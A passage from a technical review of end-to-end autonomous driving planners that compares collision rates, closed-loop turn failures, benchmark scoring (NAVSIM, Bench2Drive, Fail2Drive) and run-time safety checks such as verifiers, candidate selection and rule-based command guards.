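The number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are, because 100 variations of one scene are not 100 independent situations. Repeated tests also give different results. *VaViM and VaVAM* (Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a collision rate of 61.1% for UniAD with its correction, compared with 68.7% in the original test.

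They also found a flaw in the score. One of their faulty models scored more than 4 out of 5 because it drove off the road and never met the staged hazard, so they added measures of progress towards the destination and deviation from the intended path. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) combines safety and progress in a single measure. It also fixes the navigation command to "straight" in the staged scenarios, so that the command does not force the car back to its route while it avoids a collision. Choices like this make results from different papers harder to compare.

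### Later systems on the same test

SparseDrive produces six candidate plans for each navigation command and checks them for collisions at run time. If a candidate would collide with another vehicle's forecast position, the check sets that candidate's score to zero, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score. This is stricter than UniAD's correction, but if all six would collide, they all score zero and the rule still selects one. The check also depends entirely on SparseDrive's own forecasts.

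Published collision rates for SparseDrive range from 28.0% to 93.9%. Seyam and colleagues report the lowest figure, for the released system with its run-time steps unchanged. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports 52.7%. *Bridging Past and Future* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure and lists SparseDrive as having no post-processing. Zhang, Song and colleagues may have switched off SparseDrive's check, but that would not explain the gap between 28.0% and 52.7%. A difference of a few percentage points between systems from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one avoids collisions better than the other.

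Zhang, Song and colleagues' own system, BridgeAD, stores its recent forecasts and plans and uses them to make the next plan more consistent. Its larger version collided in 72.6% of runs without UniAD's correction and 44.3% with it. The smaller version had much weaker detection (a mean average precision of 0.423, against 0.507) but collided only slightly more often, in 76.2% of runs without the correction and 46.1% with it. BridgeAD's designers acknowledge that it still relies heavily on post-processing in dangerous situations. In one failure, the car steered away from a truck ahead, but too little, and did not slow down.

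VaVAM, built by Bartoccioni and colleagues, plans with features from a model trained to predict the next frames of driving videos. It uses only a front camera and has no run-time correction. Its largest version collided in 57.9% of all runs and 56.8% of frontal runs, compared with 92.4% of frontal runs for UniAD with run-time correction in the original test. The smallest version, trained on the least data, collided in 44.4% of frontal runs. As models and datasets grew, the cars tended to stay closer to the intended path and collide more often. Bartoccioni and colleagues suspect that the larger models had learned to follow the path too rigidly. This is plausible, since the models imitate drivers who rarely needed to leave it.

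Several newer systems use vision-language models. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports a collision rate of 59.4% for its 7-billion-parameter version. *ImagiDrive* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.5% for Impromptu VLA, a model trained on a large amount of additional driving data, and 44.9% for the best version of its own system.

ImagiDrive makes a plan, generates images of what the car would see if it followed that plan, and uses those images to plan again. It repeats this up to five times and selects the plan whose direction is closest to the average. Using the generated images reduced the collision rate from 48.6% to 44.9%. Although this process runs while the car drives, it does not test the plans for collisions, so if most of them lead towards a stopped truck, the selection favours one of those.

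| System | Run-time collision check or correction | Average collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD, larger version | None | 72.6 |
| BridgeAD, larger version | UniAD's correction | 44.3 |
| Impromptu VLA | None reported | 65.5 |
| Reasoning-VLA, 7 billion parameters | None reported | 59.4 |
| VaVAM, largest version | None | 57.9 |
| ImagiDrive, best version | None | 44.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | None reported | 37.5 |
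| SparseDrive | Rejects candidates that hit forecast vehicles | 28.0, 52.7 or 93.9 |

### Training on staged near-collisions

If planners crash because their training data contains too few emergencies, adding emergencies should help. Seyam and colleagues used a copy of each planner's final layers to search for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would cause a collision. They generated videos of 50 such scenes per planner and calculated a safe escape path for each scene. They then trained only the planning layers on a mixture of these scenes and ordinary drives.

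SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Their collision rates on ordinary nuScenes drives hardly changed. Because the perception layers stayed the same, the drops are the most direct evidence that planning caused many of the crashes. They also make rendering artefacts a less likely explanation, since the planners learned from one renderer's images and then avoided more collisions in another's.

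The improvement depended on which emergencies the training data contained. When DiffusionDrive trained on the scenes generated for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell only to 30.8%. The search also misses many dangerous situations. On recorded drives, the copy of DiffusionDrive's planner predicted only 54% of the real planner's collisions.

Theocharous and colleagues trained on 100 staged scenarios and 100 ordinary scenes, again without changing the perception layers. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while its recall of the target rose only from 93.5% to 96.7%. UniAD's collision rate barely fell, from 66.7% to 65.2%. It hit 23.1% of stationary targets instead of 33.1%, but slightly more of the frontal and side ones.

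UniAD had seemed to learn much more in an open-loop test on 20 staged scenarios outside the training data, where its distance from the safe path three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive benefited more in closed loop because they also gave it extra candidate paths for evasive manoeuvres. They did not test this explanation separately, and adding the paths without the training raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%.

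Neither study added a new run-time check. In Seyam and colleagues' tests, the trained SparseDrive avoided almost every stationary target but still collided in about one run in eight overall. The frontal scenarios remained the hardest.

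## Closed-loop tests of ordinary driving and rare events

NeuroNCAP starts with a collision about four seconds away. Ordinary driving is rarely so urgent, but it lasts much longer, which gives small errors time to grow. Researchers now compare planners on ordinary driving mainly with NAVSIM, which tests only a few seconds at a time.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

In each test, the network receives the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and outputs a four-second plan. A controller steers a simple model of the car along this plan, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM Score (PDMS). As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the name comes from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that rates its own candidate paths with the same scoring function. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*,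 give the formula as

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

Each of the five subscores lies between 0 and 1:

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) drops if the car causes a collision.
- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) drops to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- **TTC** (time to collision) drops to 0 if the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would at any moment be too close to a collision.
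- **C** measures comfort.
- **EP** (ego progress) measures how far the car gets along its route.

A plan with a progress score of 0.8 and no faults scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the plan passes too close to another vehicle, it scores 0.5, and if it leaves the road, it scores 0. In the example of the stopped truck, a plan that holds 10 metres per second hits the truck after 2.5 seconds and scores 0. A plan that brakes earlier than the human driver did loses only some of its progress score, whereas under the L2 error the difference would count as a mistake.

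In *NAVSIM*, the network plans once and never replans from the situation its plan leads to, so the test is not fully closed-loop. The recorded traffic cannot avoid the car, so the score ignores some collisions, such as those that happen while the car is standing still. A second version adds more rules to form an extended score, EPDMS, and has the network plan again from images rendered near where the human driver was four seconds later. The network still never plans from a view that its own first plan produced.

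Planners can still infer the right answer from the human driver's speed and acceleration, as they did on nuScenes. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested planners without cameras on 14 NAVSIM scenes in RealEngine, a closed-loop simulator. It reports that their gap to DrivoR, a planner with cameras, grew substantially in closed loop, where the human driver's motion is available only for the first plan. However, closed-loop testing does not always clearly separate planners with and without cameras. On HUGSIM, the simulator Look used, one of the planners without cameras scored 32.2%, against 36.4% for DrivoR.

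### Longer drives

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested UniAD and VAD in HUGSIM on drives of up to 50 seconds. On 70 nuScenes scenes with no staged attackers, UniAD completed 39.4% of the route on average and VAD 50.1%. A drive ended early if the car crashed, left the road or strayed too far from the recorded path.

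When the networks planned from the recorded positions, their distance errors were almost the same with rendered and real images, so rendering was not the main problem. Once UniAD drove itself, its error grew rapidly over time.

Lin and colleagues then left UniAD's weights unchanged and trained a second network to correct its plans, using simulated drives that deviated from the recordings. A third network chose among the corrected plans while the car drove. UniAD's route completion rose to 93.6%, and its collision subscore rose from 56.9 to 76.4 out of 100. Much of the failure could therefore be corrected without retraining UniAD's perception, though the experiment does not separate the benefit of the new training data from the benefit of choosing among plans at run time.

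*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two causes for the drop from open-loop to closed-loop performance. The first is a change in the images. Changing only their source, while keeping the car's movement the same, made planning much worse, but adjusting the network's visual features recovered much of the loss. The second, which they consider more important, is that training rewards a good four-second path from a recorded position, while closed-loop driving requires a long series of short moves and replans. This second cause covers several problems, including accumulated errors, reacting traffic and poor scoring of candidate plans, so it does not identify a faulty part of the network. The detailed scores are more specific, with DiffusionDrive scoring 95.4 for avoiding collisions in reacting traffic but only 85.5 for staying on the drivable area.

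### Simple turns

Leaving the road is also the most common failure in *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of ordinary driving so far. The study tested left and right turns of about 90 degrees at ordinary junctions, taking 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim, and 113 from Odyssey, which has routes of up to 100 seconds in four cities. All three render images from reconstructions of real drives.

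The car fails a turn if it causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, does not take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light does not count as a failure. The table gives the percentage of turns passed.

| System | NAVSIM score (EPDMS) | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
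| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Gao and colleagues' own system | 88.7 | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

Gao and colleagues also selected 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. A plan succeeded if it turned at least half as far as the driver in the same direction and broke none of four rules, including the red-light rule. AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage succeeded on 86% to 95% of these samples. In closed loop, under the more lenient rule, they passed 9% to 68% of the turns.

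NAVSIM misses the problem partly because about half of its turn samples begin with the car already turning, and the networks almost always continue the turn. At the start of a turn, a plan that wrongly continues straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds, so it scores almost as well as one that turns.

On Odyssey, Gao and colleagues' own system, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and garage passed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of turns of the same length, so a general inability to drive in a simulator does not fully explain the failures. Systems developed on one of the three benchmarks passed an average of 64% of its turns, but 36% of turns on the other two. Replacing Odyssey's controller also halved the number of turns that one version of Gao and colleagues' system passed. The pass rates therefore depend on the network, controller and simulator together.

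### A few degrees at the junction

The car left the road in 38% to 48% of the six released systems' failed turns, depending on the simulator. Only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle. In most of the rest, the car did not take the turn, stalled or never reached the junction.

On HUGSIM, each turn has eight slightly different starts. For most systems, 23% to 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The successful and failed drives separated only inside the junction, where the car's heading drifted. Ten metres before the junction, four in five drives had headings within 2 degrees of the successful ones, but two in five of these still failed.

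Gao and colleagues tested whether heading was the cause by rotating the car 4 degrees at the junction entry, on turns that a system normally passed. An uncorrected 4-degree error moves a car about a metre sideways over 15 metres. The rotation caused garage to fail 3 of 17 turns, their own system 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Each system failed for only one direction of rotation, and that direction differed between systems. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

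They also tried the reverse, rotating each new plan in turns that had failed by the car's current heading error relative to the human path, typically 1 or 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns across the tests, while rotating the plan by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3. A car could not use this correction on the road because it requires the human path, but the experiment shows that the missing correction was small.

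These results are hard to explain by undetected vehicles, because the car did not hit a vehicle in nine out of ten failed turns, although a falsely detected vehicle could still cause a stall. The systems also planned the turns well from the human driver's positions. Inside junctions, garage's planned position two seconds ahead was outside a corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from those positions, but in 12% when garage had driven there itself.

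Perception errors could still be a cause, since a slightly rotated car has a slightly unusual view, from which the network may misjudge the road edge. Gao and colleagues do not determine why the networks correct too little, and their interventions cover only a few systems. For many of these turns, the experiments do rule out the explanation that the network could not find the way round the corner, because it got round from a slightly different start.

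### Training on states the system reached itself

Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping network that the developers of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, had not designed for turns at junctions. They froze the part that processes images and trained only the later layers, which contain 5% of the weights. Training on recorded human drives raised the pass rate on AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. They then used Ross and colleagues' DAgger to train the system to return to the human driver's path from each place it reached, which raised the pass rate to 76%.

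This stage also added hand-written rules for speed. Removing the rules lowered the general driving score but did not clearly change the number of turns passed. Removing the examples taken from the system's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on the three benchmarks, as the theory of compounding errors predicts. The drop also occurred on Odyssey and HUGSIM, where the system had not trained. Since the image-processing layers did not change, they must already have supplied enough information for the additional turns the system passed.

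Training on deliberately created errors worked less well. The researchers pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the system to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them. But it passed no more turns when it drove by itself, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower than that version's.

This seems to be because the system had learned to rely on the navigation route instead of the images. Odyssey's routes can lie metres outside the lane at corners, and in this case that error went straight into the plan. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the system had driven without incident before this training, it now passed 2 with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one.

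### Which manoeuvres fail

Most turns require little negotiation with other drivers. Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark on which Huang and colleagues tested their system, concentrates on situations that require it. Its routes contain 44 kinds of scenario, with traffic that reacts to the car being tested. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that does both but finishes the route scores 42. The success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

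Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026), in *Orion-Lite*, collected success rates by type of manoeuvre, in per cent:

| System | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Giving way | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 14.1 | 17.8 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| VAD | 8.1 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| DriveTransformer | 17.6 | 35.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 | 52.1 |
| ORION | 25.0 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 30.0 | 69.2 |
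| Orion-Lite | 28.8 | 75.6 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 70.0 |

Overall success rates rose from 16.4% for UniAD to 70.0% for SparseDriveV2 in 2026, with emergency braking improving far more than merging. The camera-free network from Zhai and colleagues did very well on nuScenes but completed no route here without an infraction, so this test does require the system to respond to the road.

The table shows which manoeuvres are difficult but not which part of the system failed. When a car merges into another vehicle, the system may have failed to detect that vehicle, misestimated its speed, or detected it correctly but not accounted for it in planning. Comparing ORION with Orion-Lite tells us a little more. Gu and colleagues kept ORION's perception layers frozen and replaced its language model, which has 7 billion parameters, with a much smaller network. The success rate for giving way rose from 30% to 50%,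 so ORION's perception was already good enough for those additional successes. But every figure in the give-way column is a multiple of 10, which suggests very few routes were tested, and the gain may come from only one or two of them.

### Rare events and a rule-based planner

NavSafe-∞, which Bao and colleagues released in 2026, tests rarer events in photorealistic scenes. It has 280 scenarios of 28 kinds, taken from real driving logs, according to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026). According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), each scenario begins with two seconds of replay, then the tested system drives until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The other traffic is semi-reactive.

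Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned systems succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. Others did much worse, including ReCogDrive-IL, a diffusion planner that succeeded in 29.4%.

Gao and colleagues' summary does not specify whether the rule-based planner received the true positions of other road users from the simulator, as such planners often do. If it did, the gap of 19 percentage points combines better perception with any advantage in planning. If it used a network's detections instead, the gap would be better evidence of an advantage in planning. In either case, explicit rules can handle at least four fifths of the events, so most of the learned systems' failures were avoidable.

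Two further tests would separate the causes. One would give the rule-based planner a network's detections, as Look did with UniAD. The other would give a learned planner the true positions.

### Learned planners with perfect perception

CARLA provides the second kind of test. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes. In each pair, one route contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic with one change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian.

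Two of their planners had access to the simulator's own information. PDMLite-F2D follows hand-written rules, while PlanT 2.0 is a learned planner that receives a list of objects with their true positions. The same researchers introduced it in *PlanT 2.0* (2025) as a tool for finding shortcuts, because users can add, move or remove an object in the list and see how the plan changes.

| Planner | Source of information | Success on standard routes (%) | Success on changed routes (%) |
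|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | Front camera | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 (learned) | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True object positions | 97.0 | 95.3 |

On the standard routes, PlanT 2.0 did better than every planner that used sensors, but on the changed routes it fell behind TransFuser++. Because PlanT 2.0 has perfect information, its failures cannot come from missed objects. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0, apparently because it had learned to change lanes for cones. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path, perhaps because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would.

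The rule-based planner shows that the changed routes were solvable with information from the simulator. But its score overstates the general advantage of rules, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the planner specifically for the new scenarios, while the learned planners were not allowed to train on them.

The planners with sensors failed in both perception and planning. TransFuser++ drew a correct box around a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed. In other scenes, it drew no box around an obstacle that was clear in its lidar data. Animals with long legs, such as deer, often triggered braking because the detectors mistook them for pedestrians, while pigs and crocodiles often went undetected. SimLingo slowed down for pedestrians walking in its lane, but it often described a nonexistent car or cyclist and collided in 87% of these scenarios.

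For the four strongest learned planners, the combined driving and success score fell by about 7% when they had to brake for something unfamiliar ahead, by 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when they needed an unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

Giving a planner the relevant traffic rule is not enough either. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), reference planners that received the rule directly complied with it in 94.3% to 98.4% of cases, but scored only 64.3% to 80.0% on a joint measure that also depends on completing the drive. Training aimed at particular rules raised the score for obstacle scenarios from 3.7% to 90.8%. This result supports the argument in *PlanT 2.0* that less biased training data matters more than further changes to architecture, at least for situations that designers can anticipate.

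### A stopped car that the network has detected

PlanT 2.0 has no cameras, so its failures might not occur in a network that plans from images. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning before it plans. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 AlpaSim scenes. The rate of frontal collisions rose from about one in four to about four in five, although stopping would have required only gentle braking, at most 1.4 m/s², at the relevant moments.

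An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so the tests also used vehicles already in the recordings. In 24 scenes, the car ahead stopped and Alpamayo had to brake to avoid it. Alpamayo slowed slightly but hit the car in 13 of the scenes. When the car ahead kept driving, there were no collisions.

The researchers tested whether the model's visual features showed that the obstacle was present by making pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether it was there. A simple classifier could use those features to tell the two scenes apart almost perfectly. Yet the model planned paths that hit the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away. Some cars could no longer stop in time at such short distances, so the closed-loop tests are better evidence that the model failed to respond to the obstacle.

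Removing information about the car's recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The written reasoning had even less influence. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

They then supplied the obstacle's exact position while the model generated its path, and pushed the path away from it. All 13 collisions disappeared. The model's weights had not changed, so it could produce a plan that braked. This 2026 system had the same failure as the stopped-truck example, in which the planner did not use the perception output.

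These experiments differ in how precisely they can locate a fault:

| Design | What it can attribute | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Success by manoeuvre (Bench2Drive, NavSafe-∞) | Failure to a type of situation | Which part of the system failed |
| Paired routes (Fail2Drive) | Failure to one change in the scene | Whether detection or planning caused it |
| Rotated car or plan (LaWanle) | Failure to an uncorrected heading error | Why the network corrects too little |
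| True object positions (PlanT 2.0) | Failure to planning | Whether detection would have failed too |
| Obstacle present or absent, with a test of the features (Cercola and colleagues) | Failure to planning that ignores available information | Whether the features locate the obstacle precisely enough |

None of these tests measures what share of all closed-loop failures comes from perception. The tests that can attribute a failure to planning use scenes chosen for that purpose, and perception may matter more in heavy rain or at night.

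### Can open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Across seven systems, L2 distance error had no reliable relationship with the closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36). Across eight systems, the rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both scores rank the systems in the same order.

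PDMS is clearly the better guide, but the correlation is based on only eight systems, ranging from UniAD to designs from 2026. A test can separate old systems from new ones without distinguishing among the best. Developers also normally train systems on CARLA recordings before testing them on Bench2Drive, so the correlation compares designs rather than the same trained network in two settings.

Of the four subscores that Wang and colleagues compared, progress had the highest correlation with closed-loop performance (0.83) and collision avoidance the lowest (0.45). All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collision avoidance on NAVSIM, which leaves little variation to correlate, so the low correlation does not mean that collisions are unimportant.

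The system in *SafeDrive* (2026) had the best collision subscore and the third-best PDMS, but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the Bench2Drive scores they used do not include those penalties. Slow driving could still have lowered the score if the car ran out of time, but they do not show that this happened.

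The relationship is much weaker when the same trained network is run on both tests. Gao and colleagues' study includes four systems with NAVSIM scores. Those scores are within about three points of each other, while the systems' pass rates for turns on AlpaSim range from 9% to 54%. WA-JEPA has the highest NAVSIM score of the four and the lowest pass rate on AlpaSim, but the highest on HUGSIM. Zhao and colleagues also found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the plan.

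Closed-loop averages can hide the same differences. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA passes 68% of its turns and garage passes 51%. The HUGSIM score depends mostly on how a system reacts to inserted vehicles, some of which are designed to steer towards the car. A replay of the human drive, which cannot react to these vehicles, scores 0.15 in scenarios that include them and 0.88 in those that don't.

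## Experiments with checks at run time

In Cercola and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo stopped hitting the car ahead once its planner received that car's exact position and a push away from it. Exact positions aren't available on the road, so a run-time check has to use the output of the car's own sensors and software. Some checks adjust or replace the plan, while others limit the pedal and steering commands that carry it out.

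### Moving single waypoints

Gao and colleagues found that, on the turns in HUGSIM, UniAD's correction, which pushes waypoints away from predicted occupancy, moved single waypoints by more than a metre, sideways or along the path. This put kinks in the smooth curves that UniAD's planner had produced. UniAD had such kinks more often than any other system they tested. The kinks occur because the correction's cost function has no term that links neighbouring waypoints.

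Suppose the waypoints lie half a second apart on a straight line, and the correction moves one of them 1 metre to the left. To follow the plan exactly, the car would need a sideways acceleration of about 8 m/s², which is near the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The controller will normally smooth out the kink, so the car may not reach the corrected position. Designers could discourage kinks by adding a term such as

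λ_smooth · Σₜ |τₜ₊₁ − 2τₜ + τₜ₋₁|²

This term is zero for evenly spaced waypoints on a straight line and grows with each kink. It would also penalise a sharp swerve that the car needs to make.

As on recorded drives, the correction pushed some plans off the road. When it moved a waypoint by more than a metre, it took the plan off UniAD's predicted drivable area in 4.6% of cases and brought it back on in 0.6%. Kinks were equally common in the turns that UniAD passed and failed, so they do not explain its failures at junctions. They matter more in the staged collisions, where the correction sometimes pushed neighbouring waypoints to opposite sides of an obstacle.

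### A learned verifier

A verifier can instead move the whole plan at once. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVer*, added a second, smaller network that works as follows:

1. The driving network produces a plan.
2. DriveVer receives this plan, images from four cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and the navigation command.
3. One branch outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the plan needs changing.
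4. If the number exceeds 0.75, another branch outputs a direction û, and the car follows the old plan + 0.5 · û. Otherwise, it follows the old plan.

The direction û covers the position and heading at every waypoint. To train DriveVer, He and colleagues generated good and bad plans for 14,000 NAVSIM scenes. They labelled a plan as needing change unless its PDMS, NAVSIM's combined score, exceeded the human drivers' average of 94.8. The correct direction always pointed from the plan towards the human driver's path. DriveVer therefore never explicitly tests a plan for collisions. It also evaluates only one plan, whereas SparseDrive's check re-scores several candidates.

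The table gives NAVSIM scores before and after adding DriveVer.

| Planner | PDMS | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 89.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 | 94.7 → 94.2 | 82.2 → 84.1 |
| AdaThinkDrive | 90.3 → 90.9 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 95.2 → 94.5 | 84.4 → 87.3 |
| ELF-VLA | 91.0 → 91.5 | 98.9 → 98.7 | 96.0 → 95.7 | 85.3 → 87.2 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 → 93.8 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 90.0 → 90.1 |

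Most of DriveVer's gain comes from higher progress scores, although He et al. present it as a safety measure. The time-to-collision score fell for all four planners, and the collision score fell for two. On NAVSIM's second version, the combined score rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points, and the time-to-collision score hardly changed.

Changing good plans also does harm. When DriveVer adjusted every plan, DrivoR's score fell from 93.7 to 93.5. The verifier takes 80 milliseconds per plan on a powerful graphics card, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 80 centimetres in that time.

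### Choosing among several plans

Sural and Rajkumar's DriveSafer tests plans against other road users and the road edge. It creates variants of DiffusionDrive's highest-ranked plan, with 5% changes in heading and speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre. It then adds the second- and third-ranked plans, scores all the candidates using a map and the forecast positions of other road users, and selects the safest.

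Each candidate is a complete path, so choosing among them cannot create kinks like UniAD's, but the result can only be as good as the best candidate. In the example of the stopped truck, a plan that holds 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in four seconds, and a 5% slower variant covers 38. Both run into the truck 25 metres ahead, and a sideways shift of less than a metre is usually too small to clear it. Even the safest candidate hits the truck unless the second- or third-ranked plan brakes or goes around it.

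DriveSafer also adds three penalties in training, for waypoints that leave the drivable area, plans that come too close to the recorded positions of other road users, and acceleration that changes too abruptly.

Together, these measures reduced the number of plans with a PDMS of zero from 653 to 340 out of 12,146, the 48% reduction reported earlier. Most of the reduction came from plans that left the drivable area, which fell from 448 to 154. All other complete failures, such as collisions, fell only from 205 to 186. The collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3, and the time-to-collision score fell from 94.7 to 94.6. DriveSafer is therefore mainly evidence that a system can avoid leaving the drivable area.

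Sural and Rajkumar tested only the complete system, so their results cannot separate the effect of training from that of the run-time choice. In their formula, the road penalty counts each waypoint as either on or off the drivable area, so moving a waypoint slightly does not change the penalty, except right at the edge. The penalty would therefore give training almost no gradient unless the software smooths the edge, a step they do not describe. Choosing among finished plans needs no gradient, so the run-time choice may have produced most of the improvement. Testing the new weights without the run-time choice, and the old weights with it, would show how much each contributed.

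The run-time choice also uses information that DiffusionDrive's planner lacks. It requires a map and assumes that the car's estimated position is accurate to within a fraction of a lane. Part of the gain may come from the map itself, and an outdated map or a position error would directly affect the choice.

### Rules in training compared with guidance at run time

Software can also guide a diffusion planner while it refines a path. At each step, the software calculates which small change would lower a collision penalty and moves the path in that direction.

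In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared collision guidance at run time with driving rules in training. They started from Diffusion Planner, which receives the positions of road users instead of camera images. On the hardest scenarios of nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded drives, the original planner's collision score was 86.95 out of 100. Adding rules to the training loss raised it to 92.10, whereas adding collision guidance only at run time lowered it to 76.65. The guidance may have lowered the score because pushing the path away from one vehicle can move it towards another. The rules in training also lowered the progress score, from 92.65 to 90.07.

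*JPPD* (2026) reports the opposite effect of guidance for a robot moving among obstacles. The robot collided in 0.4% of tests with learned safety guidance, 1.0% with a fixed repulsion from obstacles instead, and 2.6% with no guidance. A step that runs while the vehicle moves can therefore help or harm, depending on how it changes the path.

### Rules over a frozen network

A guard can limit the final command without changing the plan. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* attaches such a guard to TFv6, a 2026 network that drives with cameras, lidar and radar. TFv6's weights stay unchanged. The network's command consists of steering s and a pedal value u, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle).

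Five rules set limits on the command. Four limit u, to prevent the car from hitting an obstacle on its planned path, exceeding the speed limit, running a red light or endangering a pedestrian. The fifth limits steering at high speed so that the tyres keep their grip. The guard then solves

minimise ½ · |x − x₀|² subject to D · x ≤ g

where x₀ is the network's command, x is the command the car carries out, g contains the limits, and D matches each limit to pedal or steering. Because every rule limits only one of the two, the solution is simple. If TFv6 requests u = 0.6 and the strictest rule allows −0.4, the car brakes at −0.4 and the steering stays the same.

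The obstacle rule considers only objects in a corridor around the planned path, so a parked car at the kerb does not trigger it. It calculates a safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. For an obstacle moving in the same direction, or standing still, the guard uses

d_safe = v² / (2a) − v_o² / (2a_o) + v · δ

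Here v is the car's speed, a its braking rate and δ the delay before the brakes act. The obstacle's speed is v_o, and a_o is the rate at which it might brake. The formula adds the car's braking distance to the distance it covers during the delay, then subtracts the obstacle's braking distance. For an oncoming vehicle, the guard uses the closing speed and ignores any braking by the other vehicle.

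Red lights and pedestrians require a similar calculation. A car braking at a constant rate a can stop within a distance d if its speed is at most √(2ad). If the stop line is 12 metres away and the rule assumes gentle braking at 3 m/s², this limit is 8.5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s has to brake.

The paper tested the guard on Fail2Drive, whose changed routes contain unfamiliar obstacles, and on Bench2Drive.

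| Test | Success without guard (%) | Success with guard (%) | Driving score without guard | Driving score with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, changed routes | 70.7 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, standard routes | 93.3 | 92.3 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 89 |

On Fail2Drive, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. However, infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

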